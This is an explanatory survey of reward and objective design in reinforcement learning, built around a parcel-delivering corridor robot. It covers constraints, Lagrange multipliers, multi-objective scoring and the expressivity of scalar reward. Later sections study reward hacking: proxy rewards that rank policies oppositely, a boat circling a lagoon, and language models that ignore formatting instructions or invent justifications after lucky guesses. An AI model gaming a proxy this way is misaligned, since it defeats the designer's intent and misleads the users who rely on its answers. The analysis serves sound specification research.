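In the arbiter example, the competing objective was mutual exclusion, which ruled out the policy of granting both clients' requests at every step. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose the same idea for advanced AI systems in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, where each objective guards against excessive pursuit of the others. For example, an agent that only had to make people happy might keep them in a comfortable cage, but that would fail an objective of preserving their autonomy.

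A task can meet the three conditions without requiring useful work. For example, GF A ∧ GF B meets all three because a robot that stays in one place fails and one that keeps moving between A and B passes, but the robot can do this without carrying a parcel. The designer therefore has to look for a trivial policy that still passes, add a requirement that excludes it, and repeat the search.

### The parcel task, one requirement at a time

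Replacing GF D with GF A ∧ GF B stops the corridor robot from parking at the dock. The robot satisfies the new formula most quickly by shuttling between A and B, which takes eight moves per round trip, but random movement also satisfies it.

Now suppose that staff put a parcel on shelf A every 16 steps, whatever the robot does, so the robot cannot avoid deliveries by keeping parcels from arriving. It can carry one parcel at a time, and the designer requires each parcel to reach shelf B within 16 steps of its arrival. A robot that moves between the shelves without carrying parcels fails, and one that moves at random will eventually miss a deadline. Without the deadline, the robot could delay each delivery for any length of time.

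A loop takes eight moves and a parcel arrives every 16 steps, so every second trip can be empty. To prevent this, the designer adds an energy budget. The battery holds enough for eight moves, each step standing at the dock restores enough for one, and the battery must never run out away from the dock. A delivery that starts and ends at the dock takes two moves to A, four to B and two back. Recharging then takes eight steps, which uses up all the time before the next parcel.

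| Requirement | Useless behaviour it excludes | Useless behaviour that remains |
|---|---|---|
| GF D | Parking at a shelf | Parking at the dock |
| GF A ∧ GF B, in place of GF D | Parking anywhere | Empty trips, random movement |
| Each parcel reaches B within 16 steps | Making only empty trips, random movement | Empty trips between deliveries |
| The battery never runs flat | Empty trips between deliveries | None |

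The last two requirements compete. The robot can protect its battery most easily by staying on the charger, but then it delivers nothing. Shuttling without stopping is the easiest way to deliver on time, but it drains the battery. A robot that delivers a parcel and then charges for eight steps meets both requirements. The designer can delete GF A ∧ GF B, because a robot that delivers every parcel visits both shelves anyway. On a day without parcels, that formula would only force the robot to make empty trips.

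Limits can also be too tight. If a parcel arrives every 12 steps, four arrive in 48 steps, but in that time the robot can deliver only three and recharge. The backlog grows until a parcel is late, so no policy meets both requirements, although each is easy to meet alone. Every policy then has probability zero of satisfying the specification, so the null policy scores the same as one that delivers three parcels in four.

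Looser limits have a drawback too. With a parcel every 20 steps, the robot has four spare steps per parcel, which it can use to make up for a short delay or to make two pointless moves and recharge.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) offers a way to find some impossible limits in advance. It defines, for each action in each state, the smallest remaining budget that lets the agent take the action and still be certain of staying within its limit. The same idea applies to the robot's battery. Moving from cell 2 to shelf A requires at least three units of energy, one to get there and two to return to the dock. With a three-unit battery, the robot would reach cell 2 with two units left, so no safe policy could fetch a parcel.

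### Limits on harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the task separate from the harm. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the agent chooses a policy π to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J is the expected return, C is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is a fixed limit. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

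Upper limits on harm, like other prohibitions, rarely exclude the null policy, so the task reward must exclude it. If doing nothing has a return of zero, the null policy is not optimal when any policy within the limits has a positive return. Li and Shi's advice to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act also applies here.

Suppose that working all day has a return of 10 and an expected harm of 2. If the designer limits expected harm to 3, the robot works, because harm below the limit does not reduce its score. If the designer instead subtracts 6 for each unit of harm, working scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the robot rests.

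With a limit of 1, the robot is not allowed to work every day, but always resting is still not optimal. If it tosses a coin each morning and works only on heads, its average return is 5 and its average harm is 1. More generally, if a policy has return J > 0 and harm C above the limit d, the robot can follow it with probability d/C and otherwise rest. Its expected harm is then d, and its expected return is Jd/C. So with any positive limit, the null policy is not optimal if some policy has a positive return. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also notes that an agent may have to randomize its actions to meet its limits exactly.

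The coin toss may be a poor compromise, because the limit applies only to the average, and on working days the expected harm is twice the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a limit of zero where harm means wrecking an expensive robot or crashing a car, because a positive limit permits some violations and turns part of the problem statement into a setting that someone has to tune. But if every policy that delivers parcels has some chance of causing harm, a limit of zero rules out the coin toss too. Only policies that deliver nothing remain, and the null policy is optimal again.

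### Finding the right penalty

Many algorithms solve the constrained problem by turning the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)].

If a policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and a larger λ can make its score arbitrarily low. If a policy stays within the limit, its lowest score is J(π), reached at λ = 0. So the best policy under this formula is the best policy within the limit. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises when the harm exceeds the limit and falls when it does not.

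In the example with a limit of 1, working scores 10 − λ and resting scores λ. When λ is below 5, the robot works every day and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 5, it rests every day, so λ falls. When λ is exactly 5, every mixture of working and resting scores 5, so the robot can't identify the right mixture from the score.

Real learners change more gradually, but they can swing similarly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe how oscillation and overshoot lead agents to violate their limits during training. They use a method from control engineering to adjust λ based on past violations, the current violation and its rate of change. *CSPO* (2026) instead scales each correction by how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. Restricting the agent to a set of states estimated to be safe avoids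 the multiplier, but *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) warns that this often produces overly cautious agents with low rewards and low costs.

An automatic multiplier still requires some tuning. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed values of λ, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments to find the largest value up to which agents kept more than 75% of the return they earned without a penalty. This value was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. The algorithm then adjusted λ automatically, with that value as the upper limit.

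A designer may want to allow the null policy, as long as it is not the best policy available, because it can serve as a strictly safe policy. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Slater's condition requires at least one such policy, and under this condition the constrained problem and its penalty version are equivalent. The null policy is strictly safe if doing nothing is harmless and the limit is positive. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the stronger assumption that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, because it would otherwise struggle to respect the limit early in training.

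### Sums, minimums and curves in between

When an agent has several objectives to maximise, the designer has to decide how to compare their scores. Suppose one policy scores 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a third scores 4 on both.

| Policy | Sum | Minimum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
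| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Null policy (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided policies score highest under the sum, but the balanced policy scores highest under the minimum. Changing the weights in the sum cannot make the balanced policy the best one. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the one-sided policies score 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of these is 5 or more, whereas the balanced policy always scores 4.

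The minimum has a drawback during training: it gives (10, 0) the same score as the null policy, so an agent that has mastered one objective can't raise its score until it also improves on the other. With a concave function, such as the square root, each further gain on an objective adds less to the score than the one before. This still favours balance but gives some credit for partial progress. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) designed a set of "soft maximin" functions for this purpose, based on the minimum and on the idea that losses should count for more than gains.

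Taking the minimum also does not remove the need for weights, because the result depends on the units. By the minimum, (4, 4) ranks above (3, 9). If the designer measures the first objective in units a third as large, the scores become (12, 4) and (9, 9), and the ranking reverses. Smith and colleagues call this the calibration problem and say that some choice of relative scale is unavoidable.

Smith and colleagues also warn of "decision paralysis", in which an agent with many objectives and a very cautious way of combining them never acts. Suppose an action gains 2 on one objective and loses 1 on another, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. If the agent adds the scores, acting gets 1 and is the better choice. If it takes the minimum, acting gets −1 and doing nothing is better. Doing nothing is also better if the agent applies the concave function 1 − e⁻ˣ to each score before adding, because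 the gain becomes 0.86 and the loss becomes −1.72. Combining objectives cautiously therefore rules out inaction only if inaction scores badly on at least one of them. Smith and colleagues suggest that a paralysed agent could ask a person to decide.

### Passing every test

Another way to avoid weights is to set a minimum for each objective. With a minimum of 3 on both, (4, 4) passes, while the one-sided policies and the null policy fail. With a minimum of 6, (4, 4) fails too.

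Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, train agents this way. The designer writes pass-fail tests that define success over a whole run, along with numerical measures that guide learning. The algorithm then compares pairs of runs by going down a list of rules until one of them separates the pair:

1. If both runs pass every test, they are equally good.
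2. The run that passes more tests is better.
3. If the counts are equal, the run that passes the test with the lowest past success rate is better.
4. If this does not separate them, the run with the better numerical measure wins, starting with the measure that has improved least.

A neural network learns from these comparisons to score whole runs. The algorithm divides each score into rewards for single steps and trains the policy on them.

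One task asked a simulated two-legged robot to run at a speed of 8 with its torso upright and at a height of at least 1.2. The standard reward for this task multiplies a score for posture by a score for speed:

(3 × height + upright)/4 × (5 × speed + 1)/6.

Each part of the reward is scored from 0 to 1. A robot that runs at full speed in a slight crouch, with a height score of 0.8, earns 0.85 per step. One that runs at full height with a speed score of 0.8 earns 0.83, so the reward favours the crouch. In the experiment, a robot trained with this reward stayed upright but failed to keep its torso high enough. The robot trained with tests ran as fast and met both posture requirements, although its performance varied more within a run.

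Standing still passes two of the three tests, so the second rule ranks it above a run that is fast but below the required speed and keeps the torso too low. But a robot that stands at full height can improve its ranking by starting to move, because the speed measure then places the moving run above the standing one. If the designer had tested only posture, standing still would have passed every test.

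Yu and colleagues compared the tests with standard rewards on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. The tests matched or beat the standard rewards with the learning algorithm the method was designed for. With another common algorithm, the results were similar on some tasks and much worse on others. They also proved that training moves a policy closer to passing every test if the learned scores never favour a run that is further from passing. But the algorithm can't measure how far a run is from passing, and the list of rules is only a practical substitute.

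### Needs that run down

A designer can set a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity. In homeostasis, the process by which bodies regulate quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each has a set point, and too little or too much is harmful.

Suppose shelf B should hold three parcels, and the robot's penalty at each step is the square of the difference from three. Customers take one parcel every 16 steps. Under the null policy, where the robot does nothing, the shelf is soon empty and the penalty is 9 per step. If the robot hoards ten parcels on the shelf, the penalty is 49. A robot that replaces each parcel promptly never has a penalty above 1. The null policy fails only because customers deplete the stock. Without them, an idle robot would have no penalty if the shelf started with three parcels. The robot must also be unable to stop the decline, or it could keep the stock at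 three by blocking the customers.

Some designers reward the agent for reducing the deviation instead of penalising the deviation itself. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of later deviations. If d₀ is the deviation at the start and d₁, d₂, … are the later ones, the rewards d₀ − d₁, d₁ − d₂, … have a discounted total of

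d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The agent cannot change d₀, so it maximises the total by keeping the later deviations small.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested whether agents could learn such tasks in small grid worlds. In one, the agent only had to eat as much as possible. In others, it had to keep its food level, or both its food and water levels, within a healthy range. Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms, each in three versions, for about a million steps per run.

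| Task | Random actions | Trained agents | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | 16.12 |

The hand-written rules show that a much better policy existed, so the trained agents had got stuck on a worse one. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best agent's score with one need improved only to −72.91. Pihlakas also tested the language model GPT-4o-mini once on each task. It scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. Since an agent cannot eat and drink at the same time, this suggests that the model met neither need. An agent can therefore end up doing almost nothing even when the task penalises inaction heavily.

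Pihlakas argues that specification gaming should be impossible in these worlds because the scoring combines several objectives concavely. This scoring heavily penalizes neglecting a listed need, but not one that the designer left out.

### Putting a logical requirement first

A designer can also combine a recurrence requirement with a reward or a separate limit. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the recurrence requirement absolute priority and uses reward only to choose between policies that are equally likely to satisfy it. In the paper's example, a robot patrols four rooms, but a dangling wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can take a long detour or try to repair the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. A discounted reward for each round favours the repair, because the shorter route makes up for the risk. When the requirement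 to keep patrolling forever took priority, the robot learned to take the detour. Hahn and colleagues suggest the same approach for the boat that circled a lagoon, with finishing the race as the first priority.

This ordering can encourage delay. Suppose the corridor robot earns 1 for each step at the dock and nothing elsewhere, but satisfying GF delivery takes priority over reward. The robot can rest at the dock for any finite number of steps before it starts delivering, and waiting one more step always raises the return. No best policy therefore exists, as Hahn and colleagues prove for a similar example. Their algorithm instead looks for a policy whose return is within a chosen margin of the highest possible return. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, a robot can rest for 66 steps, or for a million, before delivering parcels forever and still be within the margin.

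*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) lets the designer maximise the probability of satisfying one formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another above a threshold. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a target and can choose between an action that is always safe and succeeds half the time, and a risky one that enters an unsafe state 40% of the time. If a single formula requires the agent to reach the target safely, the risky action is better. If the designer instead requires 90% safety, the best policy uses all of the 10% risk that the threshold allows, by taking the risky action with probability 1/4 (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1). Even if every safe run of the risky action reaches the target, taking this risk raises the chance of a safe success only from 50% to 52.5%.

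Over an endless run, competing objectives can rule out the null policy and still leave an optimal policy that usually does nothing. Suppose each trip through the corridor has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting someone. A robot that delivers forever is then certain to hit someone eventually. If the designer maximises the probability of GF delivery but requires a 90% probability of never hitting anyone, the best policy makes one random choice at the start. With probability 0.1 it delivers parcels forever, and otherwise it stays at the dock forever. Wagner and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy of this form, which chooses randomly between two simpler policies at the start. A limit on harm per delivery or per day would suit this robot better than a limit on harm over its whole future.

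The learning algorithm estimates the environment's transition probabilities from experience, then solves a set of linear equations and inequalities to find a policy. With unlimited experience, the policy's shortfall on the objective and its violation of the constraint shrink to zero. Even without the constraint, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of experience.

### Reaching two goals and staying safe

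Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, build the minimum into what the agent learns to predict. For an agent that must reach two targets, the value of a run is

min{best r₁ during the run, best r₂ during the run},

where r₁ is positive only at the first target and r₂ only at the second. For an agent that must reach a target and always avoid a hazard, the value is

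min{best r during the run, worst q during the run},

where q is positive only outside the hazard. A positive value means that the agent has met both objectives.

In the corridor, let r₁ be 1 at shelf A and −1 elsewhere, and let r₂ be the same for shelf B. A robot parked at A has a value of min{1, −1} = −1, while one that visits both shelves has a value of 1. An ordinary discounted reward for each step at either shelf ranks the parked robot higher, just as a reward for each step at the dock favoured parking there.

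To find a policy, the algorithm first learns how well the agent can reach each target from every state. It then looks for states where the agent is at one target and can still reach the other. Otherwise, a one-legged robot could dive into its first target and be unable to get up and reach the second. The agent must also track which target it has already reached, as it did with an automaton.

Sharpless and colleagues compared the algorithm with ten others in four simulated environments, including a one-legged hopper and a fighter jet. It ranked first or second on every task. Most of the other algorithms often met at least one of the two objectives, but few met both on the harder tasks. In tasks with a hazard, however, avoiding the hazard counted as meeting one objective, so an agent could get partial credit without ever reaching its target.

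The theory assumes that each action has a predictable result. With noise added to one environment, the algorithm usually still outperformed the other methods, but at the highest noise levels all methods did equally badly on the task with a hazard. The plots show the best of only three training runs, so the size of the algorithm's lead is uncertain.

### Drones that cannot park

An agent that only has to reach two targets once can still rest afterwards. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So et al., 2026) extends the approach to recurrence requirements such as GF p. The agent learns to reach a state where p holds and from which it can reach such a state again. With several recurring goals, it learns a loop that passes through all of them.

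One test was a delivery task with two small drones and a four-legged robot. Each drone had to keep visiting its own target and returning to the robot for supplies, without hitting anything or entering a no-fly zone. After each visit, the target moved to a new random place, so a drone could not satisfy the specification by hovering at the old one. Hovering beside the robot would also have failed, because the drone would never have reached its target. Staying on the ground would have been safe but would have met neither recurring goal. Obstacles confined the robot to the central no-fly zone, so the drones had to meet it at the zone's edge.

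In simulation, the method had a much higher success rate than four alternatives on this task and two others. The researchers note that having many requirements made the other methods excessively cautious on the two team tasks. They then ran the delivery policy on real machines. The robot learned to anticipate the drones and move towards them, and the team made its deliveries without a crash. This demonstration shows that the policy can work outside simulation, but not how often it would fail.

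The method cannot reconcile incompatible goals. Sharpless and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to either reach a target or avoid a hazard, but not both. The value of the combined task is then lower than that of either part, so a designer cannot tell whether the task is possible by checking each requirement separately.

Scoring how well the agent meets each goal can also produce odd compromises. An agent may reach its target and then move far away to increase its safety margin, which raises its score without helping the task. The researchers mostly avoided this by scoring only whether the agent had met each requirement. When an agent may visit N targets in any order, the number of values it has to learn grows as 2ᴺ. The method also does not minimise energy use, so drones that satisfy the formula may make needless trips unless a battery limit like the corridor robot's prevents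 them.

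## How much can a single scalar reward express?

The minimum, the threshold tests and the limits on harm all compare policies by more than one number, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a single number, or scalar, at each step. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. If the hypothesis is true, designers never need more than a scalar reward.

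The hypothesis is true when the designer wants one particular deterministic policy, because some reward function makes that policy the only optimal one. A designer who knows what the agent should do in every state can therefore always exclude the null policy with a scalar reward. Difficulties arise when several policies would be acceptable, or when the designer also cares how the imperfect policies compare.

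### Tasks that no reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Each should have a higher return than every policy outside the set.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks sequences of states and actions, for example by preferring a safe arrival within thirty steps to a late one.

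"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, or a partial ordering over trajectories. A Markov reward function depends only on the current step. The paper shows that, under each definition, there are tasks that no such function can express.

Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Suppose the corridor robot alternates between shelves A and B, and on each visit attaches a red or a blue label. The designer wants the shelves to have different colours but does not mind which shelf has which. All four policies visit the shelves at the same times, so only the rewards for the labels distinguish their returns. If J(red, blue) is the return for using red at A and blue at B, then

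J(red, blue) + J(blue, red) = J(red, red) + J(blue, blue),

because each side contains the same four rewards, one for each colour at each shelf. If both policies on the left had higher returns than both on the right, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. The designer can make both acceptable policies optimal only by making all four optimal, and then a robot that uses red everywhere is optimal too. If the state also records the last colour used, the designer can reward a change of colour and the problem disappears.

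*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the result as holding in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always expresses the task.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is the sum of all the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent collects it. A designer who knows how the environment works can calculate these numbers, which leaves only the rewards unknown. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

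1. List the "fringe", which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action in a single state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return at least ε lower.
3. Find the rewards, within fixed bounds, that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards make the acceptable policies, and only those, optimal. If not, no Markov reward function can.

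The last step is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Checking the fringe is enough because a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it. In the label task, the fringe consists of red everywhere and blue everywhere, and the equation above prevents ε from being positive.

This test is stricter than the definition above because it requires all acceptable policies to have the same return. For example, if the designer objected only to the policy of blue at every shelf, the algorithm would find no solution. But a larger reward for red than for blue at each shelf would give the other three policies higher returns than that one.

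When Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random tasks in small environments, they found inexpressible tasks under nearly every setting they tried. These were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The algorithm is less useful for large tasks, because the designer has to know the environment and list the acceptable policies. Some tasks can also be expressed in each of two environments separately, but not by the same reward function in both.

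### Trade-offs, risks and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward function to rank all policies correctly. They argue that the ranking of suboptimal policies matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal one. They prove that a Markov reward function can express a combination of several objectives only if the combination ranks policies in the same way as a weighted sum of those objectives. This excludes taking the minimum, giving one objective absolute priority, counting how many thresholds a policy passes, and maximising one return while keeping another above a limit, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

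In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a scalar Markov reward can express a designer's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms, provided the discount factor may vary from step to step. Four of the axioms come from the standard theory of rational choice. One of these, independence, requires a designer who prefers X to Y to keep that preference after mixing both with the same third option.

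A limit on average harm can violate independence. In the robot example, a full day of work returned 10 and caused an expected harm of 2, and the limit was 1. Working every day breaks the limit, so the designer prefers resting. If each option is mixed with a 50% chance of resting, resting stays the same, but working becomes the earlier coin toss, which returns 5 and stays within the limit. The designer now prefers the option that includes work, reversing the original preference.

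Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories may weaken the preference between them but must not reverse it. The label task violates this axiom because blue at shelf B is better after red at A and worse after blue at A.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, so multiple drives are not an obstacle by themselves. Constrained goals are difficult because the best policy may have to be random, whereas every scalar reward has a deterministic optimal policy. A scalar reward can make the robot's coin toss as good as working or resting, but never better than both.

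Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose a designer scores each run by the square root of its total reward, so that extra reward matters less when the agent already has a lot. The agent can take a guaranteed reward of 5 or a 50% chance of 11. If it has earned nothing so far, the guaranteed reward has the higher expected score (2.24 compared with 1.66). If it has already earned 100, the gamble does (10.27 compared with 10.25). A Markov reward cannot depend on earlier earnings unless the state records them. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward function reproduces the standard risk-averse scores across all possible trajectories.

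They also describe modal tasks, which concern what the agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one building, a designer could list the places with no way back and penalise a robot for entering them. That list would be wrong for another building, and no single reward function works in every building. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability penalty specifies a task of this kind. Linear temporal logic cannot express modal tasks either, because its formulas concern only what actually happens.

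### Every formalism leaves something out

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares every pair of 17 ways to specify a task. Five of them can each express an ordering of policies that the other four cannot. The last column of the table gives, for each of the five, a preference that ordinary discounted reward cannot express.

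| Formalism | What determines a policy's score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Rewards that depend on a finite memory of earlier events | The two shelves should have different colours |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability of satisfying a formula | Returning to shelf A for ever is equally good however rare the visits |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | A delay of any finite length costs nothing |
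| Regularised reinforcement learning | Reward plus a term for how the agent randomises its actions | Choosing at random is better than any fixed choice |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function of the expected return | All returns above a threshold are equally good |

Each gain in expressiveness brings a limitation. A run either satisfies a temporal formula or does not, so in a deterministic environment no formula can rank ten deliveries above five and also five above none. Limit average reward cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in their early behaviour. Subramani and colleagues say the most expressive formalisms are probably too hard to optimise in general, so they advise designers to choose a formalism for each task. Their comparison covers only memoryless policies, and they expect some results to change for agents with memory.

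### Is scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. They imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help or build a company. They accept that an agent may have several objectives, but say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them. They also prefer a general method to one specialised for multiple objectives.

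Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the agent should receive a vector containing a separate reward for each objective. Weighted sums can miss the best compromise, as they missed the balanced policy that scored 4 on both objectives. They also reverse the argument about generality, since a scalar is a vector of length one and methods for vectors therefore cover scalars too. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when people change their priorities, whereas an agent that has only seen the total must learn again. They find the pebble collector alarming because it resembles the thought experiment in which an AI system uses all available resources to make paperclips.

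Defenders of scalar reward can answer that an agent may develop its own objectives. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a machine could do the same, but it would have to change its own internal structure. They think it is more practical for designers to supply the objectives directly.

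In a post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They describe how a scalar reward could represent a threshold on a second objective. The designer keeps a running total for each objective, checks the threshold when the episode ends and then gives the agent a reward. The agent receives nothing on earlier steps, which makes learning harder.

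When each run has its own limit on harm, the two sides disagree about convenience, since a scalar reward is sufficient in principle as long as the state includes the running totals. They disagree about what is possible when the limit applies to *average* harm over many runs. No record of the current run is enough in that case, because the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

Bowling and colleagues observe that multi-dimensional rewards express more than scalar rewards by violating at least one axiom. A limit on average harm is an ordinary engineering requirement, so it seems too quick to conclude, as a defender of scalars could, that preferences which violate an axiom are irrational.

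Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede in their post that vector rewards usually need more computation than scalar rewards and that the algorithms for them are less mature. Vector rewards also do not exclude trivial policies by themselves, since every component may be a penalty that the agent can avoid by standing still.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Even when some scalar reward would express the task, a designer may not find it. The reward used in training is then a proxy for the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* asks when improving a policy under the proxy could make it worse under the true reward. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

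J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. The paper calls a *reward function* trivial if every policy has the same return under it. This is different from a trivial policy, though every policy, including the null policy, is optimal under a trivial reward function. Because all returns are equal, a trivial reward function is unhackable with respect to any other, but the agent also learns nothing from it.

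The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no two fixed choices of rooms reveal a conflict. A robot that can toss a coin does reveal one:

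| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean everything | 3 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Clean everything with probability 7/12, otherwise nothing | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

The true reward prefers the second policy to the third, and the proxy prefers the third to the second.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's return under each reward rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum. For any other policy π, one value of λ gives the mixture the same return as π under the first reward, and one value does so under the second. For the policy in the table that cleans the attic and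 kitchen, these values are 2/3 and 1/2. If the two values differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. The values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

So a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of the two rewards is trivial or both rank every policy in the same order. (The paper's abstract omits this last possibility.) The sketch assumes that the agent makes one random choice at the start. A more technical argument extends the result to agents that randomise at each step, and to sets of only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies.

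If the set of policies is finite, as it is when a finite environment allows only deterministic policies, there is usually a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but does not rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Two policies are too few, because if the true reward ranks one higher, a non-trivial proxy must either give the same ranking or reverse it. With more varied policies, the designer can find such a proxy by changing the true reward gradually and stopping when two policies are about to switch order. Their returns are then equal, so the proxy no longer distinguishes them, but it has not reversed the order of any pair.

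The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict, because two policies may make a pair of reward functions hackable even if training would never reach either policy. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible path of training, but it does not imply that every proxy will cause harm.

### Who chooses between equally good policies?

Even an unhackable proxy can lead to a disappointing result. The proxy for the attic and bedroom gives 2 both to a robot that cleans the whole house and to one that leaves the kitchen dirty. Both are optimal, just as the parked robot and the working robot were both optimal under GF D. When optimal policies tie, the designer's reward doesn't determine which one is learned. That depends on where the learner starts, what it happens to explore and how its algorithm updates the policy.

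*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how ties between actions make behaviour sensitive to small changes in reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). The optimal policy can still change, because when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one strictly better.

For the corridor robot with a parcel at shelf A, a small change in the delivery bonus can change the best policy from resting to delivering while barely changing the best return. Each move gives a reward of −1, and delivering is better than resting when the bonus exceeds about 4.72. With a bonus of 4.71, the best policy is to rest forever, with a return of 0, while with a bonus of 4.73 it is to deliver, with a return of about 0.009.

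Xu applies this analysis to language models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound derivation earns the same reward as a lucky guess followed by an invented justification. If the reward ignores formatting, an answer that follows the user's formatting instructions earns the same reward as one that doesn't. Xu calls a model that ignores the instructions a "clever slacker" that takes the path of least resistance. But equal rewards don't favor ignoring the instructions over following them, so a tendency to ignore them has to come from the learner or the base model.

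A small extra reward term can break the tie in the designer's favour. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, minus 0.0001 for each token (a word or part of a word). A correct answer of 100 tokens then earns 0.99, while one of 1,000 tokens earns 0.90. The same penalty can favour giving up when success is unlikely. If the model needs 1,000 tokens and is right only 5% of the time, trying earns 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 on average, which is less than the 0 for an empty answer.

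When several policies earn the maximum reward, the KL penalty favours the one closest to the base model. This preserves the base model's good behaviour, but it can also preserve flaws, such as a tendency to ignore formatting instructions.

Xu also proves that behaviour changes smoothly with reward if the designer adds a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). Suppose the corridor robot makes a single choice between delivering and resting, and the randomness bonus has a weight of 0.1. Raising the delivery bonus from 4.71 to 4.73 then raises the probability of delivering only from 49% to 52%, so the robot no longer switches suddenly, but it still rests about half the time.

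## How can a specification be tested for trivial policies before training?

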